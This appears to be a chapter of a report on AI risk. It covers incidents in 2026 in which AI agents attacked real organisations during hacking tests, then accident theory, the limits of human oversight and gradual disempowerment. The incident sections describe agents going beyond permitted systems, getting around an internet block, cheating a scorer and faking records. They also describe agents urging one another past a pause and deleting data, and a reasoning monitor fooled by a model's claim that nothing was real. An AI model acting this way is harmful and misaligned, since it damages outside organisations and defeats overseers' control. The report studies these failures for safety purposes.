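In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during hacking tests. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. The testers had switched off some of the usual protections to measure what the models could do, but the tests were set up differently.

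| Incident | Disclosed | Internet access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 21 July | Blocked, but the agents got around the block | Reduced, with no monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| Claude models attack outside systems in four Anthropic tests, one of them in January | Three on 30 July, the fourth on 9 September | Open by mistake, although the prompts stated that there was none | Cyber safeguards off |
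| Agents attack outsiders in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute | 4 August | Open on purpose | Cyber safeguards off |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve hidden data to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and login details. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. In a summary of the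 investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident began with tasks that the agents could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents found a way to produce the right flags by cheating. But they had read a research paper about the tasks and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had got the flags. Most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

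An AI tool labelled the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. Neither they nor OpenAI reported any agent that aimed to hurt Hugging Face.

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task. One agent paused because it had no permission to damage outside systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though someone in charge had approved. A few agents refused to take part. When one suggested emailing the real owner of a dataset to ask for access, another told it not to. More than 90% of the agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack.

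Indifference does not explain everything the agents did. Some ruined their own chances of passing to run risky experiments for the others, which is odd for a system that is only maximising its own score. OpenAI thinks the agents may have picked up the habit of collaborating from other training, in which agents were allowed to work together. Their messages also resemble the way people write in online groups, with appeals to honour and sacrifice, so imitation may have played a part.

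OpenAI found that training had reinforced reward hacking, which had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Missing safeguards also contributed to the break-in. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

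The outside investigation was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, and it could remove confidential details from the report. The three investigators spent six days at the company and relied on AI to read most of the records. They could not question the main model, and their remit did not include asking whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of them nevertheless called the attack "a major warning shot" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

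### Four incidents at Anthropic

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The company found a fourth case in August. In all four, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target, and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

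- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them run by security firms that were checking new software. The model then used one firm's login details to enter its live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
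- An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic concluded in September that the models had shown two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The best evidence of bias comes from Mythos 5, which kept writing that the internet around it was a simulation. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence that way about 1% of the time.

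Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with small changes. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it carried on about 45% of the time with or without these signs. When they added one line explicitly stating that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never carried on with its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

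Reminders quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message about which systems it was allowed to access was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the same message came three steps earlier. This suggests that a paragraph of rules at the start of a 30-hour job may not be enough to control an agent throughout it.

The internal research model behaved better, but partly by luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the model had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. A different change, telling the model that it could report a fault that made the task impossible and end the task without penalty, worked much better. From the point where it lost its target, the model then gave up within four steps every time. A system that wanted to damage other people's computers would presumably have kept going.

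Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to hack anything and more safeguards are running. But Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it reports that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and confidential records. This investigation should go deeper than METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report, for which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report.

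Anthropic then built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was true in the exercise, so the 30% rate might not carry over to a real network. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning afterward. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

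### The British test

The British case also involved Mythos 5. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents created fake online identities and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The testers had not told the agents to stay off the internet.

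The institute did not know whether, or when, the agent had understood that its actions were real. According to the news site The Record, the institute asked for "caution and nuance" because the way it designed the test had partly enabled the behaviour. The institute also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors" that it had not expected.

### Training that OpenAI put on hold

The attack on Hugging Face also delayed OpenAI's work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models were aligned.

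OpenAI describes the cost and delay as significant, so it evidently took the attack seriously. But the pause is weak evidence about the agents' intent, because pausing would be sensible whether they were reckless or malicious.

### Are researchers reading too much into it?

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had already warned against reading human motives into what AI models do. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some researchers believed their chimpanzees were producing sentences, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that much of the signing followed prompts from the trainers. Summerfield and his co-authors, many of whom worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, thought that research on scheming AI similarly relied too much on striking anecdotes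 and attributed human traits to models without a clear theory or proper comparisons.

Part of their complaint is that the scenarios are contrived. If a researcher writes a story that leads to blackmail and a model completes it, the result may reflect the story more than the model. The incidents of 2026 are a fairly good answer to this objection, because nobody wrote a script in which agents attacked Hugging Face. The systems they entered belonged to real companies, and the behaviour surprised the people running the tests.

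The incidents do not show that agents would do the same in an office, because the testers had told them to hack something, given some of them impossible tasks and removed safeguards. But even a hundredfold reduction can leave many incidents. In a hypothetical example, if 5% of agents misbehaved in a test and ordinary safeguards cut that to 0.05%, a company that ran a million similar jobs would still have about 500 incidents. Few customers ask an agent to hack anything, but many give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, on networks where somebody has left a password exposed.

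The complaint about over-reading has held up better. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents had sought to deceive human monitors. Agents did fake parts of their own records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents did this to fool the automated scorer, and the fakes were small trials that were easy to spot. They rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted a harmful software change under a misleading description.

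Anthropic made the opposite mistake and read its models' statements too charitably. In July it said that its models had attacked real targets probably because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

Anthropic's replays are closer to what Summerfield and his co-authors wanted, because the researchers changed one thing at a time and measured what the model did. The results support the conclusion that the models were pursuing a task with too little regard for harm. The evidence for claims about what Mythos 5 privately "knew" is much weaker. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that nobody would read them, compared with 13% otherwise, but its answers also changed with the wording of the question. Anthropic also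 used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 4% of the answers Anthropic examined, the tool consistently described the model as making excuses. However, the tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so the tool may have just summarized the text.

Developers can act on the replays without settling what a model knows. OpenAI now trains its models to recognise a broken task and then ask for help or stop, much as the research model at Anthropic did every time. This precaution takes little effort and guards against an agent that is merely determined to finish its work, but it would do little to restrain a malicious one.

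## How can complexity and weak oversight cause harm nobody intends?

A complex system can do great damage even if nobody attacks it, no AI in it has a harmful goal and every part works as intended. Researchers began studying such accidents long before modern AI, mostly in aircraft and in nuclear and chemical plants. Much of what they learned applies to AI. They disagree about how many of these accidents better management could prevent.

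### Normal accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after several faults combined in a way its operators did not understand. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the accident and developed the paper's main idea in his 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. Such accidents are "normal" because the system's design makes them possible, not because they happen often.

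Complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to such accidents. In Perrow's sense, a system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do elsewhere in it. It is tightly coupled when a failure in one part spreads before people can step in. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, notes that many healthcare organisations are complex in this sense, but only hospitals are tightly coupled. A clinic that loses a patient's file can rebook the appointment, but surgeons cannot stop an operation halfway and resume it later.

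Testing each part separately can miss failures caused by parts interacting. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three that might interact. Adding safety devices can also increase the risk, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest, and managers may run a plant faster because they expect the device to protect them. Perrow preferred to divide systems into modules, so that a failure in one stays there. According to Collins, in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, Perrow thought some systems, including nuclear power, were so potentially catastrophic that people should give them up.

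Perrow counts a disaster as a normal accident only if the people in charge had tried hard to be safe. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl followed in 1986, but he does not count it because the people in charge had not made that effort. He also excludes the 2011 Fukushima disaster, because the plant's owner later admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

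Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this is the usual pattern, and that people typically knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. That is a more hopeful theory than Perrow's, because organisations can change how they treat warnings. But it is easy to find an ignored warning after an accident. Large organisations also receive many warnings that are not followed by an accident, and a fair test would have to count those too.

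### Two accidents without modern AI

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that about 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15%. Regulators traced this "flash crash" to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The trader used a program that set its rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

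The rule could work only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' finding that high-speed trading programs began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers. If this raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program would go from selling 900 contracts a minute to selling 2,700, just when the market could least absorb them. Other traders spread the fall from the contracts to ordinary shares. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The regulators did not publish their final findings until 30 September, almost five months later.

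Some people in the markets doubted this explanation, and American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market that day. Still, the selling program seems to have followed its instructions exactly, which makes the crash a fairly good example of Perrow's theory.

The CrowdStrike outage fits less well. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers. In its *Executive Summary* (2024), the company admits that a routine configuration update it released on 19 July 2024 made computers crash. The software expected 20 input fields but received 21, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from March. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes,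 but by then more than eight million devices had received it and would crash.

CrowdStrike blamed a "confluence" of shortcomings (The Hacker News, 2024), which sounds like a normal accident, but it could have avoided the tight coupling by not sending the update everywhere at once. A company that releases an update to 1% of its customers first, and waits an hour, will usually notice if their computers stop working.

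Modern AI caused neither accident. The trading programs followed fixed rules, and the CrowdStrike fault was an ordinary programming error. The damage spread because software acted faster than people could understand it, many machines reacted to each other or to the same mistake, and a rule that looked safe failed in conditions its designers had not considered. AI agents can cause damage in the same ways. But people recovered from both accidents quickly because they could stop the software and, in CrowdStrike's case, find the mistake.

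### Harder to inspect, and more of it interacting

A mistake in an AI model would be harder to find. CrowdStrike's engineers could compare 20 input fields with 21, but Anthropic needed many replays to investigate the Mythos 5 incident, and its first explanation did not hold up. Testers also have no complete specification of what a general-purpose model should do. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies Perrow's theory to AI and predicts that giving AI a broader role in a system will make the system harder to understand and normal accidents more common.

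Kroll and colleagues add that a model's benchmark scores cannot show that a system containing it is safe. They consider safety a property of the whole system, including the staff, their incentives and the conditions of use. A model that gives good medical advice may still contribute to a death if the hospital's software shows the advice next to the wrong patient's name.

AI agents also increasingly interact with other agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways this can go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude.

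Suppose 1,000 pharmacies use AI agents to order medicines, and each agent reads a rumour that a drug will run short. Each sensibly orders three weeks' supply instead of the usual one. The supplier can't fill all the orders and runs out, so the rumour comes true. Human pharmacists can also cause a shortage by panic buying, but they would read the rumour at different times, and some would ring the supplier before ordering. The agents might all order within a minute. None of them has malfunctioned, and a test of any one agent would probably have found nothing wrong.

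The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence of group effects, though only from a hacking test. A test of a single agent would not have shown that a message from another agent could get it to resume after pausing.

### When everyone uses the same model

If ten hospitals each rely on an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. That is about once in 270 million billion years. If all ten hospitals use the same model, and a shared fault has a 1% chance of bringing it down each day, they will all fail together on three or four days a year, on average.

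In both cases, an average of one hospital's system fails every ten days. But a hospital whose system fails alone can send patients to the other nine, which it can't do when all ten systems fail at once.

Even a small shared fault can make a joint failure much more likely. If 99% of each system's risk comes from independent causes and 1% from a fault they share, the chance of a joint failure on a given day is about 1 in 10,000, which works out to one every 27 years on average. An engineer who multiplied ten separate probabilities would miss nearly all of that risk. Kroll and colleagues criticise the practice of multiplying small probabilities together and then ignoring the result because it is tiny.

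Sharing a model also has advantages. Its developer can afford to test it more thoroughly than ten small suppliers could, and one repair fixes it for everybody. If those tests cut the daily chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, the hospitals will have a tenth as many failures in total, but all ten systems will fail together about once every three years. Whether the shared model is the better choice depends on how well the hospitals can work without AI for a day.

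Buying from several companies helps less if their models learned from similar data and make similar mistakes. The same problem arises when a company uses one AI model to check another, as with the Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning. Two checks provide much less protection if the same argument can get past both than if they are independent.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* also points out that decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralising does the reverse. Ten different models would be less likely to fail together, but their operators would have ten sets of faults to learn about.

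### Too many actions to check

Companies often promise that a person will oversee their AI. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes 200 actions a day that could matter, such as sending a payment or changing a file. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action can check 420 in a seven-hour day, so the company would need about 476 reviewers to check all 200,000.

If the company employs ten reviewers, they will see 2.1% of the actions. If 20 of the day's actions are harmful and the reviewers choose at random, there is about a 65% chance that they will see none of the harmful ones. Concentrating on the riskiest actions would work much better, but someone or something has to decide which actions are risky, and at this volume it would probably be another AI model. The company could also require approval before agents act, but customers are unlikely to pay for fast agents that spend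 most of the day waiting for it.

### Do people trust AI too much?

Reviewers also have to notice the mistakes in what they review. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, can make them miss these mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that effort and attitudes affect this bias.

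*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people checked greenhouse gas figures supposedly taken from company reports by AI. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put mistakes in some. Half the participants only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct ones. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures and missed more mistakes.

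But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth nor showing people three wrong figures at the start made a meaningful difference. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the participants surveyed a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably missed more of its mistakes.

The type of mistake made the biggest difference. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of mistakes that they needed to understand the rules for what counted to spot. This is worrying for oversight of capable AI, whose mistakes are less likely to be simple spelling errors. If the ten reviewers in the earlier example spotted 31% of the harmful actions they checked, they would catch about one of the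 160 harmful actions that occur every eight days.

Other studies suggest that people often trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups were more likely to reject correct AI advice than to accept wrong advice. The study did not measure whether people overlook a problem because the AI failed to mention it, which may be the more dangerous mistake for someone supervising an agent.

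*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks suited to their expertise, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the answer. Automation bias therefore seems real but avoidable, at least for experts with time to think. The shortage of reviewers looks like the bigger problem, because even an expert who trusts AI the right amount cannot check an action they are never shown.

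### Pressure to skip the checks

Reviewers cost money, and a company that employs 476 of them competes with companies that employ ten. Each company may prefer that everyone check carefully, but none wants to be the only one paying for it. Grey and Segerie say such competition makes every other AI risk more likely and more severe.

Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem. It argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence of its safety. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, and pilots were not told about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it assumed that a model with a good record as a chatbot would also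 be safe as an agent with access to payments.

Companies sometimes resist the pressure. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run after the Hugging Face attack, despite the cost. But the attack was an embarrassing public failure, and a company that has had no accidents will find it harder to justify spending money to look for what might cause one.

### Accidents as failures of control

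The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a method engineers can use to analyse accidents in which no part breaks. It treats a system as a set of controllers that keep a process within safe limits, and an accident as a failure of that control. A controller can be a person, a program or a regulator. It needs a way to act, a way to find out what happened and a reasonably accurate picture of the process.

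System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, applies this model before an accident happens. Analysts take four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what information comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, such as an action that comes too late, lasts too long, happens when it shouldn't or never happens at all.
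4. Work out what could lead a controller to act that way.

In the hypothetical water accident, the loss is sixty injured people and the dangerous state is too much chemical in the water. The unsafe action is the agent's decision to raise the dose, which it makes because of a misleading sensor reading. An analyst would then look at the operator, who is supposed to correct the agent. If the operator's screen shows the same reading, the operator will also be misled and will see no reason to step in. In that case, a second sensor would do more for safety than a second operator, because both controllers rely on a single source of information.

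Barrett and colleagues have adapted the method to AI by listing ways each part of a control loop can go wrong when it contains AI. They point out that AI can be either the controller or the process that people are trying to control. They test their list on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Older methods are mainly for finding broken parts, and work best when a system's behaviour is predictable and doesn't change through learning.

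Barrett and colleagues cover only a simple control loop in everyday operation. They leave out groups of agents and systems that improve themselves, which are some of the cases people worry about most. They do not try to solve alignment, and they consider it an open question whether STPA would work for AI far more capable than today's. Analysts using STPA can also examine only the control failures they think of.

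### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in one week of November 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide whether AI caused an accident. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the explanations given at the time:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix, not AI or agents |
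| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, after which some systems did not restart |

United Airlines and Marriott also had problems that week. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them.

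Seven failures in one week could be a coincidence. If an average week had two outages large enough to make the news, each independent of the other, the chance of at least one week with seven or more would be about 21% each year. The figure of two is invented, and chance would be a less plausible explanation if the real average were lower. Journalists also look harder for outages after a big one, so a minor fault at a hotel chain is more likely to make the news.

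The FAA's failure closely fits Perrow's account. A technician was installing a router, a device that directs network traffic, at a remote site in Arkansas. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that an attempt in October had failed, and that on 13 November the technician forced the installation through despite a flaw in a fibre optic line. This flooded a backup copper line with messages, which spread through the network and made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of 22 regional control centres. The FAA stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. By its count, airlines cancelled 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stop.

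*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports three explanations. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The manufacturer says its router worked as the installer had configured it. The transportation secretary blamed the contractor for finding the problem too slowly. These accounts, none of which involves AI, could all be true, and investigators using STAMP would examine each of them.

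AI did play an indirect part in the NSA's outage. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports that an internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days after the agency installed security fixes for PHP, a programming language. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) describes an overnight rush in October to fix flaws in PHP, which about 70% of websites use, after people found them with the help of AI.

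Even this link is complicated. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) reports that one of the two flaws dated back to a 2024 security audit. PHP's small security team could not agree on a safe fix, and the work stalled until a review by AI companies raised the alarm. During the NSA outage, Matishak reported that nobody yet knew whether AI or people had found the flaw that led to the maintenance.

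No AI system malfunctioned here, and leaving the flaws open could have been much worse, so it would be misleading to call this an outage caused by AI. But AI can evidently make a system less reliable without running inside it. If AI finds flaws faster than people can test the fixes, operators have to choose between installing a fix that may break something and leaving open a flaw that attackers may know about. AI could also make that choice easier by helping to write and test fixes.

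### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems for years with very few serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations and usually cite examples such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. Their record suggests that good habits can make up for a dangerous design, which is the main reply to Perrow.

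Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that people and AI in high-risk work must function together as an organisation of this kind. To meet this demanding standard, an AI agent would have to report its own near misses and stop when something looked odd. Several of the agents in the 2026 incidents instead explained odd signs away and carried on.

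Aviation has the best record of learning from accidents. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers' risk of death per commercial flight had fallen to about one-fortieth of its level in 1968–77. Investigators publish what went wrong, and airlines and manufacturers change their training, checklists and aircraft. Hanson reports that after the November failure, the FAA likewise turned off the function responsible for the flood on more than 60 other routers and stopped installing new ones.

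AI developers can copy some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their agents' attacks within weeks, and Anthropic's replays resemble a crash investigation. But an aircraft design stays in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash keeps protecting passengers. AI companies replace their models within months, and a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. A shared fault in AI that ran thousands of hospitals or power stations could also do far more harm than a plane crash before anyone learned from it.

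Even in aviation, the lessons do not always last. In 2009 another FAA outage delayed 820 flights. Government investigators traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician at Harris, which later became part of L3Harris.

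## Could people lose control gradually?

Some researchers worry that people could lose control without noticing in time, because it would happen through many small decisions to let AI do what people used to do. This passive loss of control would not require a rebellion or a single disaster. By contrast, a grounded fleet or a crashed computer is obvious, so people start repairs within hours.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case for this worry. Their argument has six steps:

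1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without people's work and cooperation.
3. If AI replaces that work and cooperation, people lose much of their influence.
4. AI also pursues whatever these systems already reward, including things that are bad for people, more effectively than people do.
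5. A system that stops serving people can make the others worse.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

### Why institutions need people

Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of the money now paid to workers would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it.

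Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work, and a general strike stops half of that work. The government loses 40% of its revenue while the strike lasts. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and taxes on people's work brought in only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. Kulveit and his co-authors compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and its citizens still do most of the work.

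The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading even as it ruined human communities.

### One sensible decision at a time

This could happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose two supermarket chains let AI choose their suppliers, and each spends 2% of its revenue on staff who review the choices and makes a 3% profit. One chain finds that its reviewers rarely improve anything, so it dismisses them and cuts its prices by 2%. If the other chain matches those prices and keeps its reviewers, its profit falls to about 1%. Its managers will probably dismiss the reviewers too, and fewer young people will train for a job that seems about to disappear. After ten years, there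 may be no one at either chain who could take the decisions back.

People might not feel poorer at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If people's combined income grew by 3% a year while the whole economy grew by 10%, they would be about 2.4 times as rich after 30 years, but their share of all income would have fallen from 100% to about 14%. They could then be outbid for land and energy, which is one way relative disempowerment could become absolute.

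Kulveit and his co-authors give three reasons why relying on one sector to correct another might fail, for instance if voters made the government tax AI companies and share out the money. First, influence between sectors can also work against people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to shape laws and attitudes. Second, fixing a problem in one sector can create it in another. Citizens who live on government payments lose their economic power over the state and become dependent on it. Third, companies, governments and individuals all have similar reasons to rely on AI, so no sector is likely to stay unaffected and able to correct the others.

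These are good reasons to doubt that a rescue would be easy, but they do not show that it would fail. Many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking, against the wishes of a rich industry. That took decades, and an equally slow response to AI would come too late if people's loss of influence had become irreversible by then.

### Going out with a whimper

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano presented an earlier version of the idea in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano doubted that a catastrophe would look like a powerful, malicious AI suddenly defeating everyone, and described two slower ways it could happen.

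In the first, society gets what it can measure. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. AI would widen this gap between easy and hard-to-measure goals by testing huge numbers of strategies. A police force that aimed to reduce complaints might at first prevent crime, and later hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. People would correct the measures until the systems became too complicated to follow. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

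The second route ends with a "bang". Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. During a war or another crisis, many automated systems could fail together, and people would be unable to recover. This route depends on misaligned AI, so the arguments about what training produces apply to it. The first route depends much less on those arguments and is the closer precursor to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

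In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano later explained why people could not simply stop delegating to AI. He compared widespread delegation to having 100 billion employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would oppose going back.

### One blow or many

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds through smaller harms that weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

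Suppose a country suffers a serious shock every five years. If it needs two years to recover, it is back to normal well before the next one. If debt and distrust stretch the recovery to six years, every new shock hits a country still damaged by the last, even though the shocks are no worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Surveillance discourages people from speaking freely, and criminals use insecure household devices to launch larger attacks. Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home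 to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a society that has become fragile enough. The scenario is a weak test of this idea, because a blackout across three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That example shows that harm can spread quickly, but it doesn't show that people cannot recover from it.

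Accumulative risk is easy to confuse with gradual disempowerment, which could happen while infrastructure keeps working and the economy booms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list them as separate risks that rest on different assumptions, so finding the collapse Kasirzadeh describes far-fetched is little reason to dismiss Kulveit's argument.

### Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

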